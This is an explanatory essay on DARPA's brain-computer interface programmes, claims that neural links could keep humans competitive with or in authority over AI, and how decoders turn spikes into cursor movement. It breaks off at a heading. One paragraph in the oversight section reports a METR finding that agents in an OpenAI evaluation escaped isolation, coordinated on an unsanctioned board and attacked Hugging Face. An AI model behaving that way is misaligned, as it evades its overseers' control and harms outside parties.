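# DARPA brain-computer interface programmes and the idea of keeping humans competitive with AI

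## Brain-computer interfaces and DARPA's part in their history

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine, stimulates the brain with signals from a computer, or does both. Engineers often call the recording "reading" and the stimulation "writing". People with paralysis have used BCIs to move cursors and robotic arms, and researchers have tested BCIs that stimulate the brain as treatments for depression and memory loss. The broader term "neural interface" also covers links to nerves outside the brain.

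The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded brain-computer interface (BCI) research since the 1970s. The 2015 review *DARPA-funded efforts in the development of novel brain-computer interface technologies* divides this work into restoration, which aims to return functions lost to injury or illness, and enhancement, which aims to improve the performance of healthy personnel. Some DARPA officials, and technology founders such as Elon Musk, have argued that enhancement through a good enough link to the brain could keep people competitive with artificial intelligence.

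### How DARPA funds research

President Dwight Eisenhower's administration set up DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Congress gave it $4.122 billion for fiscal year 2024. DARPA describes its programmes as research to establish a proof of concept, after which "transition partners", such as a military service or a company, must turn the result into something people use.

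DARPA relies heavily on its programme managers, who are scientists and engineers from universities, companies or the military. A manager devises a programme, sets its milestones and oversees the outside teams that do the research. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, they typically stay for less than five years. About 100 managers run roughly 250 programmes at any time. Programmes last three to five years on average, and when one ends, its money moves to other priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018) attributes much of the agency's reputation to this flat structure and its tolerance for failure.

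The arrangement suits bold experiments better than medical implants, which need years of trials, manufacturing and patient support after the first success. By then, the manager who championed the implant has usually left.

### From neuron to machine and back

A BCI that reads the brain works as a loop:

1. Neurons fire. When a person tries to move a hand or sees a flash of light, particular groups of brain cells change the rate and pattern of their electrical pulses.
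2. Sensors record the resulting voltages. Each independent recording line is a channel, and one channel may pick up several neurons or none.
3. A decoder estimates what the person intends. The decoder is an algorithm that researchers first fit to examples, such as recordings from moments when they know which way the person was trying to move.
4. A device acts on the estimate: a cursor shifts, a robotic hand closes.
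5. Feedback returns. The person sees the result, or feels it if the system also stimulates the brain, and adjusts.

*Biocybernetic Control in Man-Machine Interaction* (Vidal, Buck, Hickman and colleagues, 1976) describes one of the first working brain-computer loops, a computer maze that people at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) steered through with their brain waves. Four visual "keys" around the maze stood for up, down, left and right. The user looked at one of them, and a checkerboard pattern flashed briefly between the keys. Five channels on the scalp recorded the response in the visual part of the brain, which differed with the direction of gaze. From a training set of ten to a hundred responses of each type, a program had selected the ten samples that best separated the four directions. It used these samples to give each new response a probability of belonging to each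 direction, with a "don't know" category for poor fits. The user then saw the target move in the maze.

Performance usually rose over the first two or three runs. Vidal's team could not say exactly what people were learning, but guessed that they were suppressing muscle activity and stray thoughts that interfered with the signal. Later work gave feedback a larger role. In *Taking Neurotechnology Into New Territory*, an account from inside DARPA, Sanchez and Miranda report that seeing the decoder's output proved critical once research moved to humans, because the user's brain changed its activity to suit the decoder. Newer decoders adapt to the user at the same time.

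The maze also required its users to move their eyes, so a camera tracking their gaze could in principle have done the same job. *Brain computer interfaces for communication and control* (2011), a review of the field, calls it an interesting proof of principle that was far from practical. *The Evolution of Brain-Computer Interfaces* sets a stricter standard, requiring a BCI to decode intent from brain activity alone.

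In a closed-loop BCI, the computer uses recordings of brain activity to decide when or how to stimulate the brain, then records again. Several of DARPA's later treatments for psychiatric illness and memory loss depend on this feedback.

### What sensors can resolve, and what they cost the patient

Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG). They need no surgery and are easy to remove, but the skull and scalp weaken and smear the signal, so each electrode registers the summed activity of very large populations of neurons. The voltages are so small that the 1 to 1.5 microvolts of noise in the amplifiers Vidal's team used was enough to partly obscure the responses of people whose brain signals were smaller than average. EEG tracks moment-to-moment changes in brain activity very well, but it locates their source in the brain poorly and cannot isolate a single cell.

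A surgeon can instead open the skull and lay electrodes directly on the surface of the brain. With no bone in the way, each electrode records from a patch of tissue a few millimetres across, which still contains many thousands of neurons. The electrodes do not pierce the brain, but the operation carries risks. Much of the research with these electrodes, and with thin probes that reach deeper, has relied on people with severe epilepsy whose doctors had already implanted the devices to locate their seizures. Those implants are temporary, which limits what researchers can learn about long-term use.

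Penetrating arrays get closest to the neurons. The best known, the Utah array, is a silicon chip about four millimetres square with around a hundred short needles that enter the outer layer of the brain. The tip of each needle can pick up the pulses of individual neurons nearby. These signals are detailed enough for fine control of a robotic arm, but they come from a very small area. Implanting the array requires surgery and causes some tissue damage. Doug Weber, a neural engineer and former DARPA programme manager, said in Defense One's *The Pentagon's Push to Program Soldiers' Brains* that implanted electrodes cause repeated wounding, bleeding and healing, and fail after a few months or a few years. However, *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* cites a pilot study in which an implanted array gave control of a cursor over 1,000 days.

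DARPA describes the field as having a strict trade-off between precision and invasiveness. This explains much of the agency's history with brain-computer interfaces, since a paralysed volunteer may have good reason to accept an operation, while a healthy soldier does not.

### Bits and information rates

The number and resolution of a device's channels determine its interface capacity, which is how much neural signal it can record or deliver. A separate measure, the information rate, is how much a person communicates through the device, in bits per second.

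A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so picking one key out of 32 carries 5 bits (2⁵ = 32). Someone who makes two such choices a second without mistakes conveys 10 bits per second. Mistakes lower the rate, and adding channels raises it only if it makes the decoder more accurate or lets the person choose faster.

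Early BCIs were far slower than that. *Brain computer interface technology*, a review from the early 2000s, gave their maximum as 25 bits a minute. At that rate, a person could pick one of the same 32 keys every 12 seconds.

### Biocybernetics and the able-bodied operator

DARPA's interest began with healthy people. J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist who later directed the agency's information-processing office, published a vision of human-computer symbiosis in 1960. From 1970 to 1975, the agency funded research on whether people could perform better by learning to control their own brain waves, heart rate and muscle tension. People could often learn this control, but *Self-Regulation as an Aid to Human Effectiveness and Biocybernetics Technology and Behavior* (Benshoff, 1976) reported that the performance gains did not hold up. In one set of studies, college students who suppressed a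 slow brain rhythm called theta did better at a long monitoring task. When the researchers tried the same idea with 14 Navy petty officers at an air station, it made no significant difference to their performance on a three-hour watch.

In June 1973 the UCLA computer scientist Jacques Vidal published *Toward Direct Brain-Computer Communication*, the paper that gave the field its name. Vidal (1973) asked whether brain signals recorded from outside the head could carry information to a computer and control external equipment, from prostheses to spaceships. Thompson (1973), in *Biocybernetics*, reports on a University of California contract with DARPA that took effect in January 1972, before Vidal's paper appeared, although popular histories present the agency's programme as a response to that paper.

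The formal Biocybernetics programme started in fiscal year 1974. Its closing report, *Close Coupled Man Machine Systems Research* by programme manager Judith Daly, gives a rationale that later BCI advocates repeated almost unchanged. A computer can easily fill any number of displays with data, but the operator can respond only through a few narrow channels, which Daly calls a gross asymmetry in bandwidth. The programme was to find out whether bioelectric signals could carry more information from the operator to the computer, and whether the brain could use at least ten times as much information. Its research and products were meant for "only intact humans".

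Vidal's contract report listed a broader range of uses, covering both enhancement and restoration. It included pilots whose hands and voice were already busy, emergencies in which muscles react too slowly, and people who had lost the use of their limbs.

In one project, a Harvard team tried to build a silent typewriter controlled by electrical activity in finger and thumb muscles. Researchers at Stanford Research Institute looked for traces of specific words in EEG. The University of Illinois studied the P300, a brain response to surprising events that matter to the task, and found that it indicated where a person was directing their attention. DARPA had planned five years of work, but it funded only the Illinois project throughout. Nobody built a working man-machine loop in a realistic military setting, which Daly called the programme's major unfulfilled objective. She blamed budget cuts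 and the cost of a field demonstration, and thought more laboratory research would give better value.

Daly still judged the programme largely successful, mostly for its contribution to brain science. Sanchez and Miranda, writing four decades later, call the results of the early experiments marginal. Both verdicts are fair by different measures, because the P300 findings lasted but the pilots got no new control channel.

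### Monkeys, prosthetic arms and the return to healthy users

DARPA's interest then faded for about two decades. It revived in 1999 with a programme spanning biology, computing and microelectronics, in which the laboratories of Miguel Nicolelis, Richard Andersen and John Donoghue decoded movement from monkeys' brains. The results led to a larger programme in 2001, Brain Machine Interfaces. Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a history by the science writer Niko McCarty and the neurotechnologist Milan Cvitkovic, credits the 1999 work with several firsts. At least one of these needs qualifying, because *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* dates the first real-time control of a cursor from a monkey's cortex to the 1970s.

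DARPA openly pursued human enhancement in these years. Michael Goldblatt, who joined the agency in 1999, assembled a portfolio that included a project to keep soldiers awake for up to a week. Another programme, Augmented Cognition, aimed to sense a soldier's mental state and adjust equipment to it, for example by rearranging a cockpit for an overloaded pilot. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, reported that the programme's final phase would run through fiscal year 2006.

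By then the emphasis had moved to prosthetics. Defense One attributes the change to a public outcry in 2003 over Total Information Awareness, a DARPA surveillance programme, which drew unwelcome attention to the research on "super-soldiers". On this account, officials then presented neurotechnology as medicine while keeping the older ambition. There is some evidence for this in a programme manager's 2015 description of the mission as freeing the mind "from the limitations of even healthy bodies". A simpler explanation is that brain implants require surgery, so anyone who wanted to put electrodes in human brains after 2004, whatever their final purpose, had to begin with people who stood to gain medically. The prosthetics work was also real and expensive. Codon puts the budget of the main programme, begun around 2004 under the neurologist and Army officer Geoff Ling, at $150 million or more.

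From about 2013 the agency extended implanted systems from movement and touch to mood and memory. DARPA (2018) then announced a programme for interfaces that would extend advanced neurotechnology to able-bodied people, the same kind of user Biocybernetics had started with. DARPA (2019) explained that, because of the risks of surgery, for 18 years its implanted devices had gone only to volunteers with a clinical need, which most service members do not have.

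The table lists the main programmes. The budget figures for HAND, REMIND and N3 come from Codon, and those for SUBNETS and RAM come from Neurotech Reports (2014). For NESD, The Register's *DARPA cracks wallet to open heads* (2017) gives $60 million and Discover's *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Meld Mind and Machine* gives $65 million. The Biocybernetics total comes from Daly's fiscal summary, which prints no units, but thousands of dollars is the only plausible reading. A dash means none of these sources gives a figure.

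| Programme | Dates | Aim | Budget | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biocybernetics | Fiscal 1974–79 | Control and monitoring through bioelectric signals | About $2.7m for fiscal 1976–79 | Able-bodied operators |
| BIO:INFO:MICRO | From 1999 | Basic research, including decoding movement | — | None yet; monkey experiments |
| Brain Machine Interfaces | From 2001 | Decoding movement, perception and memory | — | None yet; animal experiments |
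| Augmented Cognition | To fiscal 2006 | Adapting equipment to a soldier's mental state | — | Able-bodied troops |
| Human Assisted Neuro Devices (HAND) | From about 2004 | Brain-controlled prostheses | At least $150m | Amputees |
| Revolutionizing Prosthetics | From 2006 | Arms that users control by thought and can feel through | — | Amputees and paralysed people |
| Restorative Encoding Memory Integration Neural Device (REMIND) | 2009–14 | Memory prosthesis | About $15m | None yet; rats and primates |
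| Systems-Based Neurotechnology for Emerging Therapies (SUBNETS) | From 2014 | Closed-loop treatment of psychiatric illness | $70m | Ill service members and veterans |
| Restoring Active Memory (RAM) | From 2013–15 (accounts differ) | Closed-loop memory restoration | $40m | People with brain injury |
| Neural Engineering System Design (NESD) | Announced 2016, awards 2017 | Recording from up to a million neurons | $60m–65m | People with lost or impaired senses |
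| Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT) | From 2016 | Faster learning through nerve stimulation | — | Able-bodied trainees |
| Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) | From 2018 | Reading and writing without surgery | At least $125m | Able-bodied service members |

### How much of it reached soldiers and veterans

In 2023, McCarty and Cvitkovic counted at least 40 DARPA neurotechnology programmes since 1999, at a total cost of more than a billion dollars, and concluded that "basically none" of the projects had become a widely used technology for troops or veterans. The count is approximate because DARPA does not keep its old programme pages up to date, and the two spent over 50 hours piecing their list together from papers and company records. Their conclusion is unlikely to reflect hostility to the field, since Cvitkovic works to advance neurotechnology and they call the programmes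 remarkably successful as science in the same article.

The memory prosthesis stalled despite early success. Ted Berger of the University of Southern California developed it in rats and primates with DARPA money, then ran out of funds before human trials. Musk gave him a million dollars. With DARPA support as well, the team then tested the device in more than 40 people with epilepsy and reported better memory on specific tasks. A company licensed some of the technology but dropped it after about a year. Dong Song, one of the engineers, told Codon that the electrodes were off-the-shelf temporary implants which come out after two weeks and could never have been part of a product. He said DARPA leaves "once the tech matures", and that paralysis and similar conditions affect too few people to support a company easily, so firms look towards healthy buyers.

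DARPA's record on adoption is poor, and adoption is the relevant measure for a plan that depends on large numbers of people using BCIs. Wide use may be a hard test, though, for an agency that aims to stop at proof of concept. The count also doesn't capture how widely DARPA's funding has spread. Codon cites one expert's estimate that the agency has directly or indirectly funded half of the US companies making invasive neural interfaces.

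In 2026 the agency was preparing further programmes. Firefox, a proposed 36-month programme, would use light to read neural activity through the skull. In September, DARPA's *Proposer Day* (2026) invited potential bidders to a meeting in Arlington, Virginia, but the agency had not yet issued its formal call for proposals. SHINE would repair faulty brain circuits by using the brain's capacity to rewire itself. The Sociable's *DARPA 'SHINE' looks to rewire human brain with neuroplasticity tech* (2026) described it in August as an anticipated programme. DARPA's *Organoid Cytomorphic Intelligence Resulting from Convergent Understanding and Information Transfer (O-Circuit)* (2026) offers $36 million over two phases for work on using lab-grown neural tissue as a low-power computer that could steer a drone by smell. The tissue does not connect to a person's brain.

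## The argument that neural interfaces could keep people competitive with AI

Officials, military writers and technology founders have proposed three ways to deal with the mismatch Daly described between fast computers and slower operators. In the military version, a BCI would let commanders keep control of weapons and software that act too fast for a keyboard. The enhancement version would give healthy people better memory or quicker thinking so that they stay capable. The merging version would couple people to AI so closely that the two act as one agent.

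### Licklider's partnership

J.C.R. Licklider influenced all three. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that before long "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly" and would think as no brain had thought before. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes pairs that cannot live without each other, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

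Part of Licklider's evidence was a record he kept in 1957 of how he spent his hours of technical work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours on calculations to put six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that his sample was inadequate, but it suggests that the delay came from preparatory work, which a computer could take over, rather than from the speed of his fingers.

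Licklider's other example was war. With the computers of 1960, a commander would formulate a problem one day, spend the next with a programmer and get an answer the following week, after the battle was over. He thought it dangerous to assume that a commander would have more than ten minutes to make a critical decision.

He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", but he proposed no electrodes. He wanted a desk surface on which a person and a computer could both draw, a wall display for teams, and speech recognition with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. Ordinary computers and phones now offer all of this.

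Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" and saw symbiosis as a long interim before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider said this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years".

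### Commanders and fast machines

Al Emondi, who managed N3, DARPA's programme for nonsurgical interfaces, made the best-known military version of this argument. In DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), he said the agency was preparing for a future in which drones, AI and cyber operations produce conflicts on timelines "too short for humans to effectively manage with current technology alone". He said a BCI that needed no surgery could let mission commanders "remain meaningfully involved". The agency suggested that people might eventually use such devices to control cyber defences and drone swarms, or to work with a computer on several tasks at once. Emondi imagined soldiers putting on a headset before a mission, as they put on protective gear, and setting it aside afterwards.

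That was the reason for the programme, but its stated goal was narrower. When N3 began, Defense News (2018) quoted Emondi as seeking a path to a safe, portable system that could read from and write to several points in the brain at once. A team could meet that goal without improving any commander's decisions. The agency's anniversary volume, *DARPA: Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency 1958-2018*, goes only slightly further, stating that such a system "could support" future efforts to improve how people and machines work together.

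Reporters made some of the bolder claims. Defense News opened its story by predicting that how fast people and machines communicate would determine how effective combat units are. GovCIO's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech* said a goal of DARPA's AI research was to create AI systems that would engage in "a kind of Vulcan mind meld" with people.

*Pentagon Studies Weapons That Can Read Users' Mind*, a 2017 conference report in Breaking Defense, mixes official statements with a journalist's conclusion. Justin Sanchez, then head of DARPA's biological technologies office, suggested that pilots might steer an aircraft with neural signals instead of the stick, but said researchers had not yet explored this in much depth. James Christensen of the Air Force Research Laboratory said people would remain "on the loop", meaning that they supervise a system and can step in. He expected the system to respond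 to the operator's intent and mental state as well as to deliberate commands.

The journalist connected these remarks to a dispute inside the Pentagon. Ash Carter, as defence secretary, had said that the United States would never let an AI decide for itself to kill someone. Frank Kendall, the official in charge of buying weapons, worried that robots waiting for human permission would lose to enemy robots that did not wait. The journalist saw neuroscience as a way to "make the humans' orders come faster". This is a fair reading of what the officials wanted, but neither promised it.

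Emondi gave AFCEA a more modest example, in which an AI system sorting data for a soldier uses a BCI to monitor the soldier's state. If the system detects from brain signals that the soldier is overloaded, it shows less data or conveys some of it through touch. This revives the idea behind Augmented Cognition, DARPA's earlier programme for overloaded pilots.

### Better memory and faster decisions

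In *AI AS IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) define enhancement as improving someone's functioning beyond the normal range or giving them a new capability. They distinguish this from merely having a useful tool. A calculator produces the right answer to a long multiplication without making its user any better at mathematics. By the same reasoning, a person who used a BCI to query an AI system would get answers sooner but might be no more capable than before.

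An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for the sea services, makes the most ambitious case for enhancement. It draws on the "OODA loop", Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat, in which a pilot observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster usually wins. The article argues that people are "output constrained": they observe and decide well but need at least a second to turn a decision into movement. That figure seems too high, since people can press a button within about a quarter of a second of seeing a light. The argument is more plausible for complicated controls, where a pilot who has chosen a manoeuvre must still make a series of precise movements.

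The writer expects the larger gains to come from memory. Service members would back up what they had learned and never need a refresher course. Once one of them had learned to fly the F-35, the others could download the skill. The writer assumes that BCIs would cut personnel, operations and maintenance costs by 10 per cent, saving roughly $30 billion a year. None of this was a DARPA goal. Its memory research was meant for people with brain injuries, and skill downloads are the writer's own extrapolation.

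The article also relied on the claim that brains were still superior to computers, which could beat people at board games but could not interpret a children's storybook. That has since changed. If the brain is the better thinker and only its output is slow, speeding up the output is an obvious improvement. The argument for doing so is much weaker when the connected computer also reasons well.

### Musk, Altman and the merge

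Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. When he presented its plans in 2019, Vice quoted him as saying that "even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind", and that a high-bandwidth interface would let people "go along for the ride". He said merging with AI would be optional. According to Euronews (2019), he called bandwidth the biggest technical hurdle, by which he meant the phones and other hardware people use to reach their computers.

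Musk set out the reasoning at greater length in August 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said that AI systems may communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second and people at bits per second, so talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree" for the AI. He also suggested why a far more capable AI might still need people. In his account, the cortex, which handles planning, is much smarter than the limbic system, which holds basic drives, yet it spends most of its effort trying to satisfy those drives. He described phones and computers as a third layer that already serves the other two, and suggested that a benign AI might join that layer, with people as its "source of will". This is an analogy, and a faster connection would not by itself make an AI system serve people as the cortex serves the limbic system.

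In September 2026 Musk also said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines, meaning how well AI systems pursue what people intend, according to *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) on the Chinese business news site 每经网. He put the human peak at about 100 bits per second.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that two species which both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". His argument does not rely on bandwidth. A merge could involve electrodes, but people might also merge by becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he thought phones and social media had already started the process.

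His later statements are milder. In May 2026, The Nation (2026) reports, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. He has also helped found Merge Labs, a company working on less invasive BCIs, in a personal capacity. OpenAI invested in it, and *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the purpose as giving anyone a natural way to interact with AI, at "much higher bandwidth". Alex Blania, another founder, told Core Memory, for *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, that such a device is as important as human-level AI because it would make the technology "meaningful to us". Blania is hoping for richer experience, which people could gain even if they fell far behind AI.

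Erler and Müller summarise Musk's reasoning as the claim that AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves, and note that the details of how this would happen are much less clear. Journalists have sometimes supplied those details themselves. Noland Arbaugh, the first person with a Neuralink implant, can use it to move a cursor, but in *The Merge*, a magazine profile of him, Vance writes that he would have AI "fused right into his brain".

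### Competing with AI and keeping authority over it

The three versions offer different benefits. Competing with AI means doing its work about as well as it does, while keeping authority over it means setting its goals, rejecting its proposals and stopping it when necessary. A commander who could never plan the flight paths of a hundred drones can still decide whether they attack. Conversely, a pilot with a very fast link might fly better than any pilot without one, yet approve every target the software suggests because there is no time to check.

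Licklider had seen something like the second case in the large control systems of his day, and he did not count it as symbiosis. Their designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so the operators did whatever the machines could not and were there "more to help than to be helped".

Emondi's 2019 statement is about authority. Authority depends in large part on who may approve an action, what the system must disclose and how people can halt it, none of which involves neural signals. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank said the command is constantly refining its human oversight of AI.

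Oversight can fail for reasons other than slow commands, because even a supervisor with a perfect neural link has to notice a problem before acting on it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

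### Five premises

For a BCI to keep people competitive, five things have to be true. The table lists them with the evidence that would settle each.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines are pulling ahead of people | AI systems improve faster than skilled people on the same tasks, including open-ended ones | Progress stalls, or continues only where a computer can check the answer |
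| 2. The link between person and machine is the main constraint | People using the same AI system do much better work each time the link gets faster | Results level off because the person still needs time to think |
| 3. A BCI can widen the link for healthy people | Able-bodied users outperform their own hands, eyes and voice on the same task | BCIs help only those who have lost these channels |
| 4. A wider link yields useful control or ability | Commanders catch more machine errors at speed, or a person linked to an AI system beats that system alone | The person adds delay or mistakes and little else |
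| 5. This can happen in time | Safe devices reach healthy users while human input still matters | AI passes that point first |

The military version of the argument requires only a weaker form of the first premise, that drones and cyber weapons act faster than a commander can follow, whatever their general intelligence. It also requires only the half of the fourth premise that concerns control.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

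The first premise is the best supported of the five. METR had access to internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

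A direct comparison with people supports the same conclusion. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They recruited 24 human experts for the same tasks. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

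AI's lead over people varies by task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, though they still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Battlefield judgement is open-ended and often impossible to check at the time, so people may hold an advantage there for longer than in mathematics or programming, but none of these sources measures that advantage.

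### Whether the link is the bottleneck

To support the second premise, Musk argues that people average less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. This counts each token as one bit, but a word chosen from 1,024 equally likely ones carries 10 bits, so someone who spoke 16,000 such words in a day would average nearly two bits per second. That is still very slow, but an average that includes sleep is a poor guide to a commander's rate while making a decision. Estimates for people who are actively doing something range from about 10 bits per second to Musk's 100.

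A deeper problem with the terabit comparison is that a trillion bits per second is a rate at which computers can move data, much of it repetitive or irrelevant to any decision, while the human figures count choices. To test whether the link is the bottleneck, researchers would have to change only the speed of the connection between the same person and AI system and measure how much their joint work improves. Licklider's few seconds of insight after hours of preparation suggest that it could improve a great deal, though his remedy was to have the computer do the preparation.

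Even the founders of BCI companies treat the third premise as unproven. Blania and his colleagues surveyed the field before starting Merge Labs and concluded that "nothing right now is actually on the path" to what they wanted. Musk says that healthy people should wait until thousands of patients have used the implants for years at minimal risk. He also wants to give paralysed patients a higher data rate than ordinary people have. A patient who could communicate faster than able-bodied people can type or speak would be strong early evidence that the technology can widen the link, and no healthy volunteer would need surgery.

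eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes Altman as saying that he "would definitely not sew something to my brain", but might want a "read-only" device that let ChatGPT respond to his thoughts. Such a device would speed up his requests, but he would still have to read or listen to the answers at the usual pace, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to follow what a fast AI system is doing.

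### From a wider link to a useful one

Musk himself gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise. He grants that compressing thoughts into a few words may force people to work out what matters most. He thinks a higher data rate would probably make communication "far more verbose", much as a simple phone app now takes up several megabytes because memory is cheap. He would still take the extra capacity. But if much of it fills with padding, a thousandfold increase in bits would bring a far smaller increase in understanding.

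The naval article describes a harder case, in which a pilot sees through the aircraft's sensors, an AI system works out the likely results of each option, and the pilot chooses. The writer insists that a human must make the decision. Yet nearly everything the pilot knows at that moment has come through the machine, and a faster link delivers bad recommendations as quickly as good ones. A convincing trial would include deliberate errors in the AI system's advice and measure whether linked pilots caught more of them than pilots using ordinary displays.

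### The timetable

Musk has long presented the work as urgent. Brown, in *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. 'superintelligence' to the brain*, quotes him as wanting Neuralink to solve the problem "sooner rather than later", before digital superintelligence arrives. In 2019 the company hoped to implant its first patient by the end of 2020, but Arbaugh received his implant in January 2024, three years later. That delay is ordinary for a medical device but long compared with the pace of recent AI progress.

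In 2024 Musk suggested that users might reach one megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. Even starting from 10 bits per second, the rate would have to double about every three and a half months for five years. Blania is more cautious about Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million. He says there is "a lot of scientific risk" and that the work will probably take many years.

How soon a neural interface would have to arrive depends on the version of the argument. A headset that helped commanders supervise drones would be useful for as long as armies want human supervision, which could be decades. An interface that merged people with AI would have to arrive while AI systems still gained something from a human partner. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and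 that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Even on his optimistic schedule, people would live alongside machines at least as intelligent as themselves for about 16 years before merging with them.

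## Reading movement and speech from the brain

Nearly everything known about how well implants can read a person's intentions comes from people with paralysis. Surgeons have placed electrodes in their motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles. The motor cortex keeps producing these commands after injury or disease has cut the route to the hand or mouth, so a decoder can still read them from the brain. A healthy person's commands already reach the muscles, so an implant of this kind would have to be very fast and accurate to be useful to them.

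### From spikes to a moving hand

Most decoders for robotic arms and cursors begin by counting spikes, the electrical pulses of neurons, in short time bins. Collinger, Wodlinger and colleagues (2013), in *High-performance neuroprosthetic control by an individual with tetraplegia*, used bins of 30 milliseconds. Each count gives a firing rate, and the decoder assumes that this rate rises or falls in proportion to how fast the person is trying to move in each direction. For a cursor on a flat screen, the equation for one neuron is:

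f = b₀ + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂

Here f is the neuron's firing rate, v₁ is the rightward velocity and v₂ is the upward velocity. The neuron fires at rate b₀ when nothing is moving, and b₁ and b₂ are the changes in its rate per unit of v₁ and v₂.

Suppose that calibration has produced these equations for two neurons, with rates in spikes per second and velocities in centimetres per second:

- Neuron A: f = 20 + 2v₁ + v₂
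- Neuron B: f = 15 − v₁ + 2v₂

If A fires at 40 and B at 30, then 2v₁ + v₂ = 20 and −v₁ + 2v₂ = 15. The only solution is v₁ = 5 and v₂ = 10. The decoder therefore moves the cursor right at 5 centimetres per second and up at 10 centimetres per second, or 1.5 millimetres right and 3 millimetres up in one bin.

With hundreds of neurons, there are far more equations than velocity components, and because neurons are noisy, no velocity satisfies all the equations. The usual compromise is least squares, which picks the velocity whose predicted firing rates have the smallest total squared difference from the observed ones. If M is the table of every neuron's b₁ and b₂, this estimate is v = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ(f − b₀).

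The noise is severe because a neuron firing at 40 spikes per second averages only 1.2 spikes in a 30-millisecond bin, and the actual count varies between none, one, two and occasionally more. If neuron A fires twice in a bin, its apparent rate is 67 spikes per second, and the same arithmetic gives a rightward velocity of almost 16 centimetres per second instead of 5. Collinger's team therefore smoothed the rates over a window of 450 milliseconds, which steadies the arm but makes it respond later. They also recorded more than 200 units a day, where a unit is one neuron or a few whose signals the electrode cannot separate. For a typical unit, movement explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in firing, and the team dropped any unit for which it explained 10 per cent or less.

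Many cursor systems use a Kalman filter, which relies on the fact that hands rarely change speed abruptly. At each step the filter predicts the next velocity from the last one, calculates the firing rates that this velocity should produce, and corrects the prediction based on how far those rates differ from the measured ones. If the prediction is 5 centimetres per second and the estimate from the latest spikes alone is 16, a filter that gives the spikes a weight of one fifth will output 5 + 0.2 × (16 − 5) = 7.2 centimetres per second. The weight depends on how noisy the neurons are and how suddenly the movement tends to change.

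Calibrating any of these decoders is difficult because a paralysed person cannot make the movements that the recordings have to be matched to. Collinger's team had a computer drive the arm to a series of targets while the participant watched closely. They built a first decoder from 80 of these trials, which took six minutes. She then steered the arm with it for another 80 trials while the computer cancelled any motion that was not directly towards or away from the target, and the team built the final decoder from those recordings. They repeated the whole procedure, which took about 15 minutes, every day.

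Other teams ask the person to imagine a movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Davis, in which a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, at first moved a cursor by trying to move his right hand as if it held a computer mouse. He told the researchers that he later stopped thinking about his hand and moved the cursor by "intuition". When the team replaced his linear decoder with a small neural network trained on up to 44 earlier sessions, the average time he needed to gain control of the cursor each day fell from 2 minutes to 48 seconds.

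After calibration, the user corrects many of the decoder's errors. Because the decoder outputs a velocity, someone who sees the hand drifting left can steer it right before it misses. This makes a rough decoder usable for reaching, but a wrong word is harder to correct this way.

### Jan Scheuermann and the robotic arm

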